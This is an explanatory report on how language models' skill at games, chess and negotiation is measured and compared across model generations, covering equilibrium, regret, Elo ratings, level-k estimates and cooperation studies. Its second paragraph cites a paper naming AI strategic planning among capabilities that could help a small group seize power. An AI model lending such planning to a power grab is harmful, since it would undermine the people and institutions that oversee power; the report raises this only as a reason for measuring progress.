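# How language models' measured skill at strategy and negotiation has changed across generations

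## What is measured and how model generations are compared

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write, answer questions and hold conversations. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them tasks where the result depends on what someone else does, such as card games, chess, haggling over a price, job-offer negotiations and simulated crises between states. These tasks require strategic reasoning, which means choosing well when other players are also choosing and may have different goals.

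Interest in this skill is partly political. A faction, army or company whose advisers plan better than its rivals' has an advantage, especially if the rivals cannot hire the same advisers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists strategic planning, along with weapons development, persuasion and cyber offence, among the capabilities that could help a very small group seize power if that group alone had access to them. The paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts, which was far beyond the systems available when it was published. People therefore want to know how fast the skill improves from one release to the next, and whether that improvement supports a forecast that AI advisers will surpass every human strategist.

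### Generations and reasoning models

A model generation is one release in a developer's line of models. OpenAI's line gives the simplest chronology. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of eight models. The largest had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022 and turned one of its models into ChatGPT at the end of that year. By OpenAI's account, it had people rank alternative replies, built a scoring model from the rankings, and then tuned the chatbot with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. GPT-4 followed in 2023.

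On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a new kind of model that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models are called reasoning models, and a model's thinking budget is the amount of text it may generate as reasoning before it acts. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more thinking time. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, a chat model released four months earlier, solved 12%.

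GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several more models followed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios (2026) quoted the company's own verdict on it in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Google opened its latest frontier model to developers and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and Willison (2026) noted that day in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that it cost a fifth less than its predecessor. Version numbers are a poor measure of how models differ, though. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and the step from GPT-4o to o1 involved different kinds of training, and a comparison of two releases cannot by itself show which change produced the gain.

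### What counts as playing well

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each must post either a high or a low price for the day. The table gives their profits, with station A's first.

| | B posts high | B posts low |
|---|---|---|
| A posts high | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A posts low | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here, both stations charging the low price is the equilibrium, because a station that switches to the high price alone drops from 6 to 3. Both would earn more, 10 each, if they both charged the high price, but that is not an equilibrium because either station could then cut its price and earn 12. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can leave every player worse off than another outcome would.

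Regret is how much less a chosen move earns than the best available move would have. If B posts low and A posts high, A earns 3 but could have earned 6, so A's regret is 3. If both post high, A's regret is 2. Researchers can use regret to grade individual decisions, even in a game the player wins by luck.

A player can have zero regret against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who does that, a player who always picks rock has zero regret in every round, since all three moves earn the same on average. But anyone who notices the habit can win every time with paper. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-generated betting games, graded language models' moves by their regret against an equilibrium opponent and found that the models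 typically do not randomise as equilibrium play requires. So it separately estimated how much an opponent could win by exploiting this. For the strongest models, the amount was small, about 0.06 chips per deal.

In a negotiation, a party's walk-away value is what they get if no deal is reached. Textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Suppose a seller needs at least 60 for a machine because another customer has offered that much, and a buyer can pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. The surplus is the value the deal creates above both walk-away values, here 100 − 60 = 40. A price of 75 gives the seller 15 of the surplus (37.5%) and the buyer 25 (62.5%).

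When price is the only issue, the parties can only divide the surplus of 40, but with more issues they can also increase it. If early delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, a contract that includes it creates a surplus of 46, and a pair who forget to discuss delivery lose 6 of that surplus. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests adapted from business-school courses, reports both each side's share of the surplus and efficiency, which is the surplus achieved divided by the largest surplus possible. The pair who forget delivery have an efficiency of 40/46, about 87%, however they split the money. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so a study that reports only who got the better price misses how much of the possible surplus the parties achieved.

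A seller whose lowest acceptable price is 60 but who accepts 55 has a surplus of −5, which is worse than walking away. The next generation's average score goes up if it stops taking such deals, or if it learns to hold out for 85 instead of 75. The first improvement is a compliance gain, from breaking fewer rules and limits, and the second is a judgement gain, from choosing better among valid options. An average score alone does not separate them. Simulated international crises are harder to score because there is usually no agreed table of payoffs from which to compute regret or surplus.

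### Three ways to compare generations

The simplest method is to give old and new models the same test, so that a difference in scores needs little interpretation. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o and o1 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4o scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%. The method works as long as the old model is still available and scores are far enough below the maximum to show improvement. After o1, a later model could gain at most about five points on MATH, however much better it was.

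Games and negotiations allow something else, which is to let the models play each other and infer a rating from the results. The best-known relative rating is Elo, which chess federations use. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the expected score of the higher-rated player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. With equal ratings, d = 0 and E = 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should take about three points in every four games. After each game the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, in proportion to how surprising the result was. If a single game can move a rating by at most 20 points, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 5 for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

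The formula uses only the difference d. If model A is rated 1200 and model B is rated 1000, adding 1500 to both ratings changes none of the predictions about their games. A 200-point lead could therefore separate two beginners or two grandmasters. Placing the models on the human scale requires games against a player of known strength. If A scores 50% against a chess program rated 1500 among human players, then A is at 1500 and B at 1300 on that scale. If A scores only 9%, the formula puts A about 400 points below the program, at 1100, and B at 900.

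Relative ratings also change when the pool of models changes. Shadarevian and colleagues rate models by the chips they win and set the scale so that the ratings sum to zero. If three models are rated −1, 0 and +1, and a newcomer joins that is four chips stronger than the middle one, the ratings become −2, −1, 0 and +3. The former leader drops from +1 to 0 even though its play hasn't changed. Rankings also depend on what the ratings count. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted their table on wins instead of chips, the order of the models changed somewhat (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order).

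For negotiation, Zhu and colleagues adapted the same idea to shares of the surplus, so that taking 55% counts for less than taking 80%. Ordinary Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, so their method fits all the matches at once. It also corrects for who spoke first and for roles that are easier to play. They set one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at zero and report the others relative to it. Zero is only a reference point and doesn't indicate whether Gemini 2.5 Flash bargains like a novice or a professional.

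An anchor gives a rating an absolute meaning. The anchors in use are fixed opponents, solved games and human groups.

Chess programs are the usual fixed opponents. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* places language models on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website, by having them play programs of known strength there. It rates Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at 2178, and Gemini 4 Carbon, from November, at 2243. This 65-point gain is weak evidence of progress between generations, because the older model had played only 18 games and the newer one 13, and their 95% intervals (1973 to 2384 and 2038 to 2449) mostly overlap.

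A solved game is one for which a computer has worked out an equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can expect to do better than break even against equilibrium play once both players have played each seat, so a score of zero is an absolute reference point. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 games. Five frontier models broke even against the solution, to within the margin of error, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. Equilibrium play is about as firm a reference point as there is, but the hardest games in the set, on which the models differ most, were too large to solve on one machine. Only matches between models can rank them on those games.

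Most readers want to know how models compare with humans. OpenAI used simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, to rate its models against human competitors. GPT-4o had an Elo rating of 808, in the 11th percentile, and o1 had 1673, in the 89th. The percentiles place GPT-4o near the bottom of the human field and o1 near the top, whereas the ratings alone would show only that o1 was far ahead. The value of such a comparison depends on which humans are in it. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business-school students negotiate a job offer, and the pairs reached 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. That is a useful benchmark for students at the end of a negotiation course, but a model that beats it could still be well short of the best human negotiators.

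### What can spoil a comparison

Four hazards recur in the studies, whichever method they use.

- Developers retire old models. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, and according to Private DevOps the original GPT-5 goes on 11 December, which leaves researchers with old published scores in place of a rerun.
- Prompts and harnesses change. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the situation, collects its moves and handles invalid ones, and when Zhu and colleagues added modules for tracking the talks and planning each round, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 80% of the possible surplus to 90% with no change to the model.
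- Tests saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that MATH and another standard set of mathematics problems could no longer tell frontier models apart.
- Test material gets into the training data. Well-known games come with decades of published analysis, so a model may recall a good move that it could not have worked out. Games that branch differently each time reduce this risk, as *LLM Chess* (2025) argues for full games of chess, and newly invented games reduce it further.

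## Short game-theory experiments

In the simplest test of strategic reasoning, researchers describe a game in a paragraph and ask a model for its move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) prints a typical prompt, for a game with two players and two actions, A and B. If the model plays A, it gets 4.2 points when the other player plays A and 4.4 when the other plays B. If it plays B, it gets 9.6 and 7.9 in the same two cases. The prompt also says that all players want as many points as possible, lists the earlier rounds and asks for the next action. B earns more whatever the other player does, so a model that answers A has made a mistake. Researchers give a model such prompts many times and compare its choices with the equilibrium or with those of human subjects in the same game.

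In these experiments, a model only has to name one of the listed options, so there are few rules it can break. Differences between generations are therefore more likely to come from arithmetic, judgement, or the models' goals than from breaking rules.

### GPT-4 and its predecessors

The usual starting point is *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). The first version dates from May 2023, two years before journal publication, and the models are from that period: GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They played one another in 144 kinds of two-option game, for ten rounds each. Every answer was a single token, so no model could reason in writing before it chose.

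Akata and colleagues scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have won if both players had played in its favour. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 0.730, text-davinci-003 0.839 and GPT-4 0.854, so most of the gain came before GPT-4.

Two games showed where GPT-4 was strong and weak. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the petrol stations' pricing problem. Cooperating corresponds to charging the high price, and defecting to charging the low one. GPT-4 scored well, mainly by defecting. After the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when that player was a program that cooperated in every later round.

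In the other game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. When they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often settle into taking turns. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, which earned it 10 points every two rounds when alternating would have earned 17. When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's moves from round 5 onwards, so it had not missed the pattern. It started to alternate once the prompt asked for a prediction before each move. When 195 people played against GPT-4, the same change to the prompt led them to coordinate with it more often and score higher in this game.

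### Counting steps of reasoning

Much of the later work estimates how many steps of reasoning a player takes. In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who gives no thought to the others picks at random, which averages 50. Economists call this level 0. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and picks two-thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, and the next two levels pick 14.8 and 9.9. In general, level k picks

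50 × (2/3)^k

which shrinks towards 0, the equilibrium.

The starting point of 50 is a convention with some support. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) identified 11 of 72 human subjects as level 0, and these 11 suggested 49.82 on average. The average was 62.35 in the earlier experiment that the paper followed.

Deeper reasoning does not always win this game. People's first guesses average about 37, which makes the winning number about 24.7, so a player who picks the equilibrium loses. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a study in which frontier models guessed around 18, well below the target. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, against recorded human play, and the best won 17% of sessions. Whether that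 is a good result depends on group size, since an average player in a group of six would win about as often. Level-k estimates therefore measure only part of the skill, because they capture how many steps of reasoning a player takes, while winning also requires predicting how many steps the others will take.

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The mixture depends on a single number, τ (tau), which is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. With τ = 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. Those players would pick 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 on average, so the two-step player picks two-thirds of that, 26.7. Kader and Lee collected 100 responses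 from each model and found the τ that fitted them best. They compared three standard models with three reasoning models in three games, and took the human figures from published experiments.

| Estimated steps of reasoning (τ) | Two-thirds of the average | Half of the average | Four-thirds of the average | Two-player guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
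| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Human subjects | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The two-player guessing game gives the clearest ranking. Each player tries to match a multiple of the other's guess, and the players have different multipliers and permitted ranges. Suppose player 1 may guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of player 2's guess, while player 2 may guess from 100 to 500. A player 1 who reasons one step ahead (level 1) assumes player 2 will guess 300, the midpoint of the permitted range, and so guesses 150. Over 16 such games, o1 took about three steps of reasoning and human subjects just under two. The 95% intervals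 overlap (1.78 to 4.08 for o1 and 0.81 to 3.00 for people), so o1's lead is likely but not certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only standard model in this game, took 0.69 steps. Kader and Lee left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 because both almost always failed to calculate the best reply, even when told the other player's guess.

In the other games, all six models passed the same check, so their low scores there reflect a failure to anticipate the other players, which is closer to a failure of judgement. When Kader and Lee had the models play the two-thirds game for ten rounds and told them the result of each, nearly all of them ended up guessing close to 0, and the reasoning models got there sooner.

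The 11–20 game reverses the ranking of people and models, so claims that reasoning models surpass people at strategic reasoning should specify the game. Each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People took about three of these steps and o1 took 1.2, perhaps partly because economists have published less about this game than about the two-thirds game. The human benchmark also varies with the experiment. In the two-thirds game, it is 0.00 when the instructions specify a group of 11 players and 3.01, from a different set of subjects, when they leave the group size open.

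### More models and step-by-step prompts

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, reached a similar view after testing 22 models on 13 games. Their version of τ also accounts for random mistakes and for some games being harder to interpret. Three reasoning models had the highest or joint-highest score in several games: OpenAI's o3-mini in seven, DeepSeek-R1 in five and o1 in four. In the basic mixed-motive game, a type of prisoner's dilemma, o1 scored 0.14 and the chat model GPT-4o scored 1.67. Seventeen models beat human subjects in the only game for which the study had human data.

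They also tested whether prompting could replace training by asking 13 models to reason step by step before answering. This helped in some games and hurt in others. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26, but GPT-4o fell from 1.54 to 0.51. In the basic cooperation game, Claude 3 Opus fell from 3.39 to 0.27. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 3.41 to 0.08 in a game about interpreting another player's signals. Models that started very low tended to improve a little. With 30 runs per game, individual estimates are noisy, but the results show no sign of a general benefit. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the conference version of the paper, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) add that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. The reasoning models' lead is therefore hard to attribute to the extra text alone.

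### Cooperation across generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a much larger experiment, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games in 51,906 trials for about $1,950. The games covered cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, risk and strategic depth. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Under 1% of answers failed to name a valid option.

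The models scored fairly similarly on coordination and strategic depth. Coordination scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06, and depth scores ran from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of 0.11. Feedback may explain why these gaps are smaller than those Kader and Lee found. Most of Affonso's games gave feedback after every round, and feedback brought even the standard models in Kader and Lee's experiment close to equilibrium. One of the five depth games also has a faulty reference answer. Affonso gives 15 as the equilibrium request in a version of the 11–20 game where the lower request wins, but a player facing 15 would do better to ask for 14 than to tie. The similarity in depth scores is therefore weak evidence that the generations reason equally well.

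Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Across generations of OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

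Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%. The headline range also combines results from two experimental designs. Sixteen models, most of them small, played one another as well as fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each, and their cooperation rates ranged from 23.0% to 71.5%.

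Play in the final round can reveal reasoning that similar averages hide. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so a player who wants only points should defect in that round. A player who expects this has no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People mostly don't follow this argument in the early rounds, and 10 to 20% still cooperate in the last one.

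| Cooperation rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as cooperation for its own sake and the Gemini pattern as building a reputation to exploit it at the end. Affonso concedes, however, that the Claude models may simply not be applying backward induction.

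### Skill and disposition

A change in a model's cooperation rate is a change in its disposition, meaning its aims and how far it trusts others. Skill is how well its choices serve those aims. Suppose the other player cooperates in the last round of Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. The model earns 5 points and the other player 0 if it defects, while each earns 3 if it cooperates. Cooperating therefore lowers the model's own score by 2 but raises the combined score by 1, so the better choice depends on the model's aim. Affonso planned prompts that would state a goal but did not run them at scale, so neither choice can be marked wrong against an agreed aim.

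Even when the only goal is to maximize one's own points, the best cooperation rate depends on the opponent. One of Affonso's fixed strategies, tit-for-tat, cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, constant cooperation earns 10 × 3 = 30 points and constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Against a program that always defects, constant defection is best. So GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection is close to equilibrium play, yet it would miss more than half the available points against tit-for-tat. The fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and the rise in Google's Flash models are therefore neither gains nor losses in skill. Low estimates of τ can also reflect a willingness to cooperate rather than a lack of skill, which may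 explain o1's low score in Jia and colleagues' mixed-motive game.

Some choices are mistakes for a player with almost any goal. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games under five cover stories, such as a business meeting or a chat between friends. In one of the games, the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is best both for the player and for the pair. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the cover story affected its choices more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 showed more skill because it followed the payoffs, though only coarsely. It treated the four games as two types, cooperating in one type and defecting in the other. In Affonso's data, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the other player had defected (22.2%) than after the other had cooperated (14.3%), which rewards opponents for defecting.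 GPT-4's refusal to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes was also a mistake, since it lost points by refusing. Counts of such errors can track skill across generations, but overall cooperation rates cannot, and the same caution applies to how readily models escalate in simulated crises.

### Familiar games and training data

Kader and Lee's results partly support the objection that models are recalling published analysis of these games. Replacing two-thirds with one-half leaves the reasoning unchanged, yet GPT-4 fell from 2.39 steps to 0.56. The three reasoning models held up much better, all staying above two steps. With four-thirds, guesses should climb towards 100, and every model except o1 dropped to zero steps. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. But people also do badly with four-thirds, so difficulty probably explains part of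 the drop. In a two-player version, where the lower number always wins, o1 played almost exactly at equilibrium, while GPT-4 reached 0.87 steps.

Teo goes further, arguing that models recognise the type of game and retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for it. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in a game where four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People pay in less as the rounds go by, but Qwen's contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, in line with theory, but did not defect when the prompt identified the last round. This suggests that they recalled a general rule without working out its consequences. However, the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and Affonso's results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro show that larger models do respond to the last round, though they may have learned that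 response from a textbook.

Several studies changed how the games were presented. Akata and colleagues renamed and reordered the options, swapped points for dollars or coins, and added cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma and still failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. Changing the Battle of the Sexes payoffs altered which option GPT-4 stuck to but did not make it alternate. These checks rule out recall of one particular text, but a model could still recognize the type of game. Freshly generated games are a better test for that.

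Changing a game's payoffs so that the right answer changes is a more informative test. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) took seven well-known games, gave each five sets of payoffs and asked a GPT-3-era model for the best reply to a naive opponent. The model got 10 of 35 right, fewer than a coin toss would be expected to get. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 17. With two worked examples that listed the outcomes and compared their values, it got all 35. Familiarity with the games was clearly not enough, but the model could apply a procedure to payoffs not in the examples. Because the examples supplied that procedure, the model mostly had to keep careful track of the outcomes and their values.

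Long matches against varied opponents are harder to memorise. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments to argue that models reason. It points out that many of the situations were new, that each model had its own style, and that the models' written explanations tracked their opponents' behaviour. The first argument is the strongest, since distinct styles could come from training and a model's written explanation may not be what produced its move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in such a tournament, but adjusted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy halfway through. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found a similar limit in six models. Those trained to reason did better when they could find the best move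 by analysis alone, but struggled to infer an opponent's strategy and adapt to it.

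## Chess, poker and Diplomacy

In chess, poker and Diplomacy, a model has to follow a changing position, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the game. In a two-option game, a misjudgement loses a few points and the next round starts afresh. Chess players can both see the whole position, but poker players can't see their opponents' cards, and Diplomacy adds negotiation among seven players. Specialised programs play chess and poker better than any human, which provides a firm standard for comparison in those two games.

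### Chess ratings since 2022

An independent developer runs ChessBench LLM, which rates models released from November 2022 to November 2026. On each turn, the model receives the position, the moves so far and any of its earlier reasoning, and replies with a single move. ChessBench LLM allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. It lists each model's rating and the share of its moves that were legal at the first attempt.

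| Model (thinking budget) | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov 2022 | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 | 92.9% |
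| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | Aug 2025 | 1085 | 688 to 1482 | 22 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | Mar 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | Apr 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 345 | 223 to 468 | 48 | 92.8% |
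| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |

Ratings can be negative because the developer set no minimum. A program that picks its moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, the lowest on Lichess, and the early chat models and o1 all fall below it. The random program plays badly but never breaks a rule. In four games that ChessBench LLM logged on 3 December 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo forfeited within two to five moves. Ratings this low mostly measure whether a model can finish a game, since even a small error rate adds up over dozens of moves.

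OpenAI's chat models made no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The big jump came with o3, which is rated almost 1,200 points above o1. Because o3 also makes far fewer illegal moves, it is hard to tell how much of that jump came from choosing better moves. From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, the rating rose by another 662 points, while the legal-move rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Illegal moves were already so rare that most of this later gain must come from better moves.

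GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is one of two models that don't fit the trend. It rates above every other OpenAI model until September 2026. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran hundreds of games against chess engines and estimated its rating at about 1750, although it made illegal moves in 16% of games. Carlini, who connected it to Lichess, thought it played like a human. In one game it reached a strong position and then sacrificed a rook for an attack that didn't work.

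The most likely explanation is the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues a text, and when that text is the written record of a chess game, continuing it means choosing a move. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports the blogger Dynomight's theory that recasting this task as a conversation makes the moves much worse. If the theory is right, GPT-4's rating of 6 is a poor measure of how much chess it had learned, and part of the later rise may have come from recovering skill that chat training had made hard to reach.

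The other exception is GPT-5.5, which rates about 770 points below GPT-5.4. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.5 rated between 378 and 523 at all four thinking budgets, over 181 games in total. More illegal moves can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.5 at its low thinking budget chose a legal move on the first attempt 98.0% of the time and rated 523, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 97.9% of the time and rated 1866. GPT-5.5 played poker better than its predecessors, so its drop in chess doesn't show a general loss of strategic skill.

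The developer's rough conversion to the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, puts the best models at the level of club players, with GPT-6 Astra at about 1763 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 2040. A grandmaster needs 2500. Ratings in the middle of the list are less reliable than those at the top, because no fixed opponent is rated between the random program at 400 and a weak engine at 1628. The developer also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

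Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 newly generated positions, each with a single best move. The research group also gave five human players 20 of the puzzles each. The players, rated from 1700 to 2400, solved between 40% and 75%. No frontier model had reached 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025. The players' puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, so the models were probably further behind than the difference in scores.

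### Rule-following and move quality

*LLM Chess* (2025) measured the two separately. Its harness lets a model look at the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. A model loses the game if it fails three times to give a valid action or takes ten turns without moving. The model never has to work out which moves are legal, so compliance depends partly on how well it operates the software.

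The opponent in the main test moved at random, and each model played it 30 times.

| Share of games | Lost through failure to follow instructions | Drawn | Won by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 29 non-reasoning models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| o3 (medium) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o and o3 both followed the instructions perfectly, yet GPT-4o won only one game in 30 and o3 won all of its games. GPT-4o usually shuffled its pieces until the game reached the move limit. Project co-author Saplin had already noted on an early project page that language models won no games against random play. By comparison, the random program won about 10% of its games as White against a copy of itself. Following instructions better would have let more of the early models finish their games, but GPT-4o's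 results suggest that most of those games would have ended in draws.

To grade individual moves, the study used an engine's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula that Lichess uses to turn an evaluation c into a chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1)

A level position has c = 0, which gives a 50% chance of winning. A player who loses a rook for nothing is about 500 centipawns behind, and the chance falls to 14%. A move that lowers the chance by 30 percentage points or more counts as a blunder. GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found the engine's best move 4.1% of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves with a low thinking budget and 4.2% with a medium one. Its rate of best moves rose from 10.8% to 19.5% with the same change in budget. More thinking led to better moves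 as well as fewer failed games.

With a low thinking budget, o3 reached a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale against an engine with adjustable strength, slightly above the average player there. ChessBench LLM gives o3 a rating of 1334, but the two ratings aren't comparable because ChessBench LLM used different prompts and another website's scale.

Small changes to the harness had large effects on scores. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that o4-mini only had to choose a move, its score against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7% (a draw counts as half a win). When they instead removed the list of legal moves, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, but Grok 3 Mini's fell from 61.7% to 36.7%.

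### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tests how much of the models' chess is recall of published analysis. It compares three groups of 500 positions: familiar, unusual and scrambled. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers produced the unusual ones by playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position in the database. For the scrambled ones, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, creating boards that would almost never occur in a real game.

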